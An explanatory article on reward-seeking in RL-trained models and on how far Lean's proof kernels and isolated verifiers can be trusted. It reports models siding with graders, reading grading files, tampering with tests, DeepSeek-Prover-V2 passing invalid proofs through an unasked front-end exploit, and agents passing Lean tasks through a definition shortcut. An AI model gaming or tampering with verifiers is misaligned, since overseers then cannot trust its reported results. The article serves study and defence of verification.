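A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The main results use a logarithmic version of this gap because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers went to this trouble partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so. The researchers also found that they needed to pair the grader with a rival. In early trials with one authority at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. To check the paired method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On a set of short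 Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one valuing honesty and the other task completion.

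| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted completion barely changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it honest, even though the same documents claimed that the leadership wanted the opposite. Across 14 coding evaluations with neutral questions of style, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

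Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Such a model need not tamper with the grader. It may work out which function the grader computes and satisfy that function honestly. But its behaviour depends on what the grader rewards as well as on the task, which brings it closer to aiming for a pass. The o3 versions also searched for and read grading files in up to a third of samples on some evaluations, though reading a grader does not alter it.

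The results cover only coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. RLVR also does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and finding no effect.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if the verifier never looks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, can track this. A simplified version shows the idea. Let *t* be 1 if an answer involves reasoning about the grader and 0 if it does not, let *r* be the answer's reward, and let *p* be the share of answers with *t* = 1. Suppose each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to that probability and to how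 far its reward lies above or below average. The change in *p* is then proportional to the covariance

Cov(*t*, *r*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (pass rate with the trait − pass rate without it).

If half the answers involve such reasoning and pass 60% of the time, while the rest pass 50% of the time, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, which is positive, so the trait spreads. Answers with and without a flattering comment above a sorting function pass equally often, so the covariance is zero and such comments show no consistent trend. In a simulation with GRPO, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became less common, although the reward function did not depend on any of them.

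Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Practice at working out what the checker will accept on one task may carry over to many others, whereas skill at sorting helps only with sorting and related tasks.

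The post uses a toy model to make the assumptions behind this hypothesis explicit. In the model, each attempt either involves reward-seeking or does not, and each approach improves with use. Reward-seeking wins once training is varied enough, if it starts with an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills. Either condition could fail. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too and is not reward-seeking. Another suggested that reward-seeking may not be worthwhile if it depends on skill at each task anyway.

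If the formula is right, both the verifier's quality and the variety of tasks matter. Reasoning about the grader should add little to reasoning about the proof when the proof checker is sound and the statement is well chosen, but it could add a great deal when the tests are weak and the model can change files.

### What isolation changes

The standard defence against tampering is isolation. The verifier runs in its own process, often on another machine, and receives the output as a file that it reads as data and never executes. The system that wrote the output has no permission to change the verifier's files.

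This works well for proofs, since a checker only has to read them, and Lean can export a finished proof as plain data for a separate checker. Programs are harder to judge this way because a test suite has to run the code it judges. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, therefore treats that code as potentially hostile. Its verifier works in a separate container (a sealed-off software environment) on a copy of the agent's files. It rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that cannot change the score or read the expected results. It also shuts down the agent's processes before computing the reward.

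In trials designed to break earlier versions of these verifiers, attacks succeeded by altering the recorded score, replacing part of the test software or reading hidden answers. Another program succeeded without tampering by storing its previous results, which made an encryption routine look 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The researchers stopped this by making the verifier vary its inputs. Isolation does not stop exploits like this, because they satisfy *V* as written.

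If isolation is perfect, the computer reports "pass" only when *V*(*x*) = 1. Even a system that aims only to get a pass then has to satisfy *V*, so its developers do not need to know whether that is its aim. This is a large practical gain, but isolation does not change the system's aim. The same system may tamper with a later verifier if it can change that verifier's files. Fetzer's point also applies here, since isolation is a property of a physical set-up and lasts only as long as the hardware and software enforcing it work as assumed.

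Isolation from the start of training can influence which habits form, because attempts at tampering earn nothing and so should become rarer. The small Qwen model, for instance, would have gained nothing by changing its target if the test had used the original one. But a model that works out what the grader rewards and then does the work properly still earns the full reward, and Højmark and colleagues note that training then cannot penalise the reward-seeking behind it. A fall in attempts also doesn't prove that the aim has gone, since the models that Wu and Tang trained stopped tampering for a while and then resumed.

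Developers could try to discover a model's aim by deliberately leaving a file editable and watching whether the model changes it, but a capable model may recognise the trap. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between grader and user in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted the style that the user preferred. A model that aims to get a pass and suspects that someone is watching the file has good reason to leave it alone.

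## Proof checkers: what a small kernel guarantees and how it has failed

Proof checkers are easy to isolate, and they check every step of a proof instead of a sample of behaviour. They should therefore be better than any other mechanical verifier at withstanding an author who would cheat if that were easier than proving the theorem. Language models have now tested this, usually because people asked them to look for bugs and at least once because training rewarded exploiting a bug.

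### Untrusted search and trusted checking

Suppose a Lean user wants a proof of the earlier theorem that swaps "*a* and *b*" but does not want to write it. The user types the formal statement and calls a tactic. Then:

1. Lean's front end, whose main part is a program called the elaborator, translates the statement into the kernel's language.
2. The tactic searches for a proof by any method, which may include asking a language model. It produces a proof term, an expression that spells out every logical step. Here it would be the one-line proof shown earlier.
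3. The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement.
4. If the two agree, the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, the record of definitions and theorems that later proofs may use. If they differ, it reports an error.

*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the elaborator or the tactics to produce valid proofs, because the kernel rechecks their output. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which a recipient can check without trusting the sender. Whether a person, a tactic or an AI found the proof, the kernel receives the same term and no information about the author's reputation or motives.

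Anyone who distrusts Lean's kernel can also write another one, called an external checker, to check the proofs that Lean exports. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing one, says that this takes more than an afternoon but is feasible for amateurs.

### What a user still has to trust

An accepted proof depends on several things besides the proof term:

- the kernel's code, which may leave out a check that the logic requires;
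- the compiler and runtime that turn this code into a working program, including the library that handles very large whole numbers;
- the hardware;
- the consistency of the logic, meaning that its rules do not allow anyone to prove a contradiction;
- the procedure around the kernel, which must ensure that the kernel ran on the right theorem and that the proof made no extra assumptions.

The last item needs care because Lean lets users leave gaps. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean records it as an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. But the list of permitted axioms is a file that somebody can edit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which a change relaxed that list and let an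 unfinished proof through. An audit caught it 14 minutes later.

Users can also enlarge the trusted part without noticing. The tactic `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code and treating the answer as proven. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this extends trust from the kernel to the whole compiler, where known bugs have produced proofs of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Because anything follows from `False`, one such proof lets an author "prove" any theorem.

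In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) start from the known result that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Equiconsistent means that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other, so a contradiction in Lean's logic would also be a serious problem for set theorists. Bresolin and Mamino show that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of them.

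A consistent system can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". But *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that consistency is enough to guarantee the truth of one important class of theorems, which state that every whole number passes some test a computer can carry out. If such a theorem were false, some number would fail the test. The computation showing this would disprove the theorem, so the system would contradict itself. The Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a certain function equals zero, is equivalent to a statement of this kind.

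### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a kernel that never ran

Kernels had a good record until recently. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its release history. The first well-known case of a model cheating Lean did not involve the kernel.

In spring 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Lean users soon noticed that some of its accepted proofs were invalid. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three, one on the MiniF2F benchmark and two by a smaller version of the model on Putnam competition problems.

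The trick used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem and inserts a `sorry` when it cannot finish the proof. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. But in the version DeepSeek used, the front end dropped the warning if the proof also jumped between levels of Lean's hierarchy of types. The front end also did not add the theorem to the environment or send the proof to the kernel. DeepSeek seems to have counted the proof as a pass because Lean reported no problem.

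Nobody had asked the model to look for a bug, and Rute knew of no one who was already aware of this one. The smaller model used the trick often, which suggests that training had reinforced it. It counts here as an exploit rather than tampering because the model did not change Lean's code.

Simply requesting the theorem's axioms would have caught it, because Lean would have returned an error saying that no such theorem existed. The strictest check in common use at the time, rerunning the kernel on everything Lean had exported, would have missed it because the false theorem was not in the export. A commenter in the same discussion expected any model trained by reinforcement learning to use whatever exploits it found, and urged laboratories to use the safest available checking during training. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* later gave the same advice. The effect on DeepSeek's results was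 probably small, since Rute expected the MiniF2F score to fall by one problem.

Two days later, Rute (2025) asked for a trusted tool that compares a submitted proof with the theorem it should prove, and for Lean's developers to treat any failure of that tool as seriously as a kernel bug. The Lean community has since released one called comparator. According to Lean's manual, the user writes the formal statement in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submitted code can touch, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the submission's statement matches the user's and replays the proof through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both.

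### People search for bugs with AI

In March 2026, people using Anthropic's Claude to look for faults found seven bugs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly known as Coq. Most of the cases that followed also came from people searching with a model. A month later, *who watches the watchers* reported a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which let a program write past the memory set aside for it. Lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct, runs on that runtime. Their proof covered the program but assumed that the runtime was correct.

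The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of 22 July, credits Patrick Hulin with finding a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions that contained a free variable, a name that refers to nothing. A malicious metaprogram could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

Metaprograms, such as tactics, are code that Lean runs while it builds a proof. Lean's manual warns that they can take any action on the user's computer, and that once one has compromised the computer, no later check means much. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts that when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he compiled it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

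Hulin's bug required the metaprogram to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat were already available. Comparator was safe because it runs its final check outside that process, but the next bug got past comparator.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any whole number above zero eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in the programming language Rust.

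De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains how in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel mishandled nested inductive types. An inductive type's members are built by a fixed list of rules, and the type is nested if those rules wrap it inside another type, as when a tree's branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler auxiliary type. If the wrapper took an argument that none of its contents used, the translation dropped that argument and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an ill-formed expression there and derive `False`.

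Nanoda did check that argument, but an unrelated bug made it skip a check on expressions that extract one part of a larger object. The disproof put an invalid expression of this kind in the place that Lean's kernel did not check, and nanoda wrongly accepted it.

Both bugs were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic. Lean's front end would have caught the bad expression, but a metaprogram can bypass the front end and send definitions straight to the kernel, so some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, and because the kernel should not depend on an untrusted program to avoid building bad expressions.

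Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Another user had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, only a week before the kernel bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. It is also unclear from De Moura's account whether Kumar had asked the model for a bug or for a disproof.

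### The August bug hunt

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three of these fixed definite soundness bugs and a fourth fixed a possible one. Only one of the definite bugs could get past comparator when comparator used Lean's kernel alone. De Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes this search found.

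*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues found by OpenAI's AI-driven testing. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two proofs of `False`. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, displayed a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof exploited a faulty low-level function for cutting up text, in the software beneath the kernel. The company had found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

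These searches show that the kernel's clean record was weaker evidence than it looked. Few people had searched hard for such bugs, and searching became much easier in 2026. A training run that used Lean's kernel as its judge in June would have relied on code in which these searches soon found several ways to prove `False`. The searches do not show models cheating to get a proof accepted.

### Two checkers against a searcher

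The usual advice is to check important proofs with more than one kernel. How much this helps depends on where the bad proofs come from.

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one random bad proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given bad proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, because people do not choose them to get past the checkers.

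A searcher, however, needs only one bad proof that both checkers accept. If it tries *N* random bad proofs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*N*. That is 63% for a million attempts, and a model in training can make a great many.

A searcher that learns from each verdict may need far fewer attempts. Suppose it can run the two checkers separately, as anyone can with Lean's and nanoda, and finds a separate trick to fool each one after an average of 1,000 attempts per checker. If both tricks fit into one proof, it needs about 2,000 attempts in total instead of a million. Kumar's disproof combined tricks in this way. Each extra independent checker multiplies the protection against honest mistakes by 1,000, but a searcher that learns needs only another 1,000 attempts to fool it.

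The errors may not be independent either. Suppose one checker also accepts one in ten of the bad proofs that the other accepts, because the checkers' programmers followed the same design. Both then accept one random bad proof in 10,000, which is 100 times as many as if the errors were independent. Lean's official kernel shared a bug this way with lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro is writing in Lean together with a proof of its correctness. Lean4lean's handling of inductive types is ported from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too.

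The numbers in this example are invented, and real exploits for different checkers can't always be combined in one proof. A proof term that exploits a bug in one checker may be what makes another reject the proof. But the example shows why a second checker is most useful when it was written independently, and why users have to keep both up to date. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof.

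### Rechecking in a sandbox, and Paulson's dissent

Lean's developers responded with more checkers and easier ways to run them. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that version 4.35.0 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports a project's proofs and rechecks them inside a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option adds four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and two newer ones, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a variant of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted, whereas an ordinary program might carry on and give a wrong answer.

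*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) notes that replaying a proof through the official kernel reveals whether a theorem was added to the environment without the usual check. Only a separately written kernel protects against a defect in the official kernel itself.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that any of this is the right approach. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He considers stored proof terms a constant burden, kept for the sake of a backup check that may fail when the kernel does. He prefers a design from the 1970s in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, so the system need not store proof terms. He would also keep the kernel's rules to a minimum and derive conveniences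 such as inductive types from them. In Lean those types are built into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was.

Two days after Paulson wrote, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of the mistakes OpenAI's search had found. This weakens Paulson's point about independent checkers but does not refute it, because the testers had found those faults by deliberately looking for them, and nanoda had not flagged a proof that somebody was relying on.

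Paulson's case for a simpler kernel is stronger, and Lean's developers partly agree, since they are now simplifying theirs. But stored proof terms have an advantage when the author may be hostile, because they make it easy to run the check where the author's code cannot reach it. Paulson's design suits honest authors who make mistakes. Using it against an author who can run arbitrary code beside the kernel would require some other form of isolation.

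### A kernel with a proof of consistency

Adding checkers makes an undetected bug less likely, but proving a checker correct could rule out a whole class of bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, came to try this. He began on 30 July with a program that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system modelled on set theory. For each proof it accepted, it would also produce the reasons why that proof was sound. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

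Con-leche replaces those repeated justifications with one proof about the checker itself. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each proposition corresponds to a set and each proof of it to a member of that set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. Con-leche also needs about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib.

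De Moura states the proof's assumptions. It assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so that kernel must have checked at least this theorem correctly. The proof concerns con-leche's source code, so a bug in the compiler or runtime could still make the program run incorrectly.

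Con-ron addresses the last of these. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs run on different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both is unlikely to have been accepted because of a compiler or runtime fault. As with other pairs of checkers, a searcher could still look for a fault in each.

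Bugs in the official kernel were the reason for writing con-leche, but Claude's consistency proof still relies on that kernel and could in principle exploit an undiscovered bug in it. Trusting this proof is still better than trusting every future verdict of a complicated, unverified kernel, because the proof is a single fixed object that other checkers can recheck and people can study for years. An unverified kernel has to judge correctly every proof anyone submits, including those designed to fool it.

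The same holds if someone verifies the next layer down. A proof about the compiler would need a checker and a description of the processor, and a proof about the processor would need assumptions about physics. People also have to read and understand the formal statement of each proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* therefore lists proving the kernel correct in a further theory as one of three remedies. The other two are checking again with an independent verifier and keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

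### Checking the Riemann hypothesis in a day

The repairs were soon tested when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. They followed four questions that Buzzard had set out a week earlier, confirming that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that the proof was valid.

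For the last of these, they ran the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers on an exported file that contained only data, so malicious code in the original 17 million lines could not reach the checkers. They describe the guarantee from con-leche and con-ron as "relative to set theory", which matches the assumption behind the consistency proof.

Sutherland (2026) recorded some of the runs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes. Con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict at first because they did not support one of the types in the proof. A failure of completeness like this delays checking but lets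 no error through.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI agent, but readers who trust neither him nor Claude can rerun them on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory. He published the files, their digital fingerprints and instructions for repeating the checks. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export.

### Whether models exploit Lean unasked

Much of this work responds to the worry that an AI agent might quietly exploit a bug in Lean when the honest proof is too hard. Breitner calls the worry theoretical. In December 2026 he wrote that he had never seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

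DeepSeek-Prover-V2 seems to contradict Breitner, since nobody asked it to use the `apply?` bug. His claim could still hold if he means agents that set out to find a bug. DeepSeek's model may have found the trick by chance and repeated it because it earned rewards, without representing it as cheating. The difference hardly matters to someone relying on the proofs, because training selected a way past Lean that its developers had not noticed, and the outputs counted as proofs until people looked closely.

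The kernel bugs would have been harder to find by accident. The `apply?` exploit needed one common tactic and a jump between type levels, both of which can occur in ordinary attempts. The Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram that sent a carefully malformed definition directly to the kernel. This may be why the known case of unprompted cheating involved the front end. Models under pressure also have easier options than attacking the software. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a research swarm of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

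Two people who work with formal methods have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator will turn out to be flawed. To count, the proof must claim a significant result and attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find.

The bettor on the affirmative side, who also has a background in cybersecurity, argues that laboratories will train heavily on Lean because it gives clear rewards, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether some surfaced when a model was hacking its reward. He does not count the Collatz disproof as a near miss. By his account, Kumar cheekily used it to launch a company, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see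 the cheat.

His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by models, but is betting that people will notice quickly. An exploit of a kernel bug has to pass through the exported file, where it cannot run code, and specialists can examine that file in many ways. For example, Lean's front end immediately rejects the malformed Collatz definition when it is written back out as ordinary source code.

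His argument is convincing for a small exploit, because there is little to search, but less convincing for one buried in millions of lines, as he partly concedes. The Riemann proof shows that the community can run many checkers on a very large proof within a day, but that proof was correct, so it did not test how fast people would find a flaw that every checker had missed. He also admits that his analysis is least developed for valid proofs whose formal statement differs subtly from the intended one. Such a proof would also count for the affirmative side.

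## The gap between the formal statement and what was meant

Even a flawless kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the theorem people care about, which is the first of Buzzard's four questions. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement requires and what the people who wrote it wanted.

### A false Fermat and a trivial Goldbach

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. In his Xena post, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. With the names changed, it is:

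```
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In Lean, `ℕ` includes zero, which makes the statement false. If *x*, *y* and *z* are 0 and *n* is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still accepts the definition, because a false statement can be well-formed. Nobody can prove it, so anyone who tries has a good chance of noticing the mistake. Requiring *x* and *y* to be above zero fixes the statement.

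A statement that is too weak causes more trouble, because the proof goes through. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a look-alike. For an even number *n* of at least 6, the intended claim is that some odd primes *p* and *q* satisfy *p* + *q* = *n*. His version requires instead that

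(*p* + *q*) ∸ *n* = 0, where *a* ∸ *b* = max(*a* − *b*, 0).

The symbol ∸ stands for Lean's ordinary subtraction on `ℕ`, which stops at zero because `ℕ` has no negative numbers. The result is zero whenever *p* + *q* is *n* or less, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every *n*. For *n* = 20, Lean computes 6 ∸ 20 = 0, although 3 + 3 is 14 less than 20.

The proof contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms, and it passed all six kernel checks in the online version of comparator. The kernels correctly accepted it because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and it gave the right sum only for 6.

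So a finished proof is good evidence that the formal statement is not false, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Honest authors make both kinds of mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited five widely used collections of Lean problems in 13 variants, about 10,300 problems in all. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings, meaning that the checker could not rule out a dangerous case. They include 1,518 possible divisions by zero (Lean defines 2/0 as 0) and 796 subtractions that might stop at zero, as in the Goldbach example. The same problem may also appear in several variants and be counted more than once. In 398 cases the checkers found proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions, and 208 of those cases are in one collection, ProverBench.

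Contradictory assumptions are easy to write by accident. One problem involved a smallest period *N*, and its formal version assumed that no number below *N* was a period. Zero always counts as a period under the definition used, so the assumption could never hold and any conclusion followed from it.

Such faults make scores too low in some cases and too high in others. The auditors corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another collection, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

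Warnings from a program may overstate the problem, but expert readers have also found many errors. *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. The count depends partly on how strictly one reads. When *Fyan* (2026) rechecked the labels of 300 statements from *ReForm*'s benchmark, 56 changed from faithful to unfaithful and none changed the other way.

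Sometimes the error is in the English statement of the problem. In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn and Buzzard (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, discussed the news on the Lean forum, where Buzzard first asked for an expert to confirm the statement. Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle solved the version without that condition, which Erdős probably did not intend and whose answer follows from a known result.

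Someone formalizing Problem 480 mistakenly required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0, and the mathematical physicist John Baez recounts that Aristotle exploited the error to find a trivial proof. A prover can do this without being devious, because it searches for any proof of the formal statement and the error allows an easy one.

### Papers whose Lean code proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and he has the impression that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. A reader told only that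 the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily believe Lean had checked the conjecture.

Even where the code states the right theorem, a reader may have to take its definitions on trust. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement is a few lines long, but its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, exceptional cases that are mostly missing from Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond those in Mathlib.

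Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable if the only worry is accidental mistakes. A wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false, so every attempt to prove it would fail. The proof is weaker evidence if the same system writes the definitions and is under pressure to finish, because it may then choose definitions that make the theorem easier to prove. The swarm of research agents did something close to this when it passed Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition.

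### A wrong specification in verified cryptography

When people verify a program, the formal statement they prove is that the program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. ML-KEM is a US standard for agreeing on encryption keys that should withstand quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* describes two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM used by the cryptographic library libcrux.

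One error is in a function that restores a compressed number *x* by computing 3329*x*/2^*d* and rounding to the nearest whole number. Rounding is usually done by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder, so the function should add 2^(*d*−1). The specification instead added 1664, which is correct for the neighbouring compression function, where the divisor is 3329. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the result is 1664/2 = 832 when it should be 0.

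The specification contained a wrong constant but the program was right, so a proof that the program met the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software found that the project's build settings accepted this proof without checking it. If the program had contained the same wrong constant, even a complete and fully checked proof would have certified the error. Symbolic Software's post is one side of a bitter dispute with CE Labs, the library's developer, but its arithmetic is easy to repeat. CE Labs had stated that nobody had found bugs in its verified code.

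### A theorem about translation

Because people make so many mistakes in formal statements, one alternative is to have an AI translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, which researchers call autoformalisation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that doing this faithfully is "harder than any computational problem". They mean this in a precise sense that is narrower than it sounds.

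Their argument uses a textbook passage that looks harmless. List all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in *k* + 1 variables as *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. For a given *e*, let *n*ₑ be the least natural number *n* for which

*pₑ*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *xₖ*) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *xₖ*. Let *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1). The passage then claims that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1.

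If *n*ₑ exists, this is school algebra. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *n*ₑ does not exist and the claim refers to nothing, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, when *k* is at least 9, no program can decide for every *e* which case applies. No program can solve the halting problem in general, which asks whether a given program ever stops, and this problem is harder because even a machine given the answer to every halting question could not decide it.

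The proof encodes programs as polynomials, so that *n*ₑ exists exactly when a corresponding program runs forever on at least one input. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of *n*ₑ makes the problem harder, with no upper limit. A translator that always returned either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, however many layers there were, would have to solve a problem harder than any version with a fixed number of layers.

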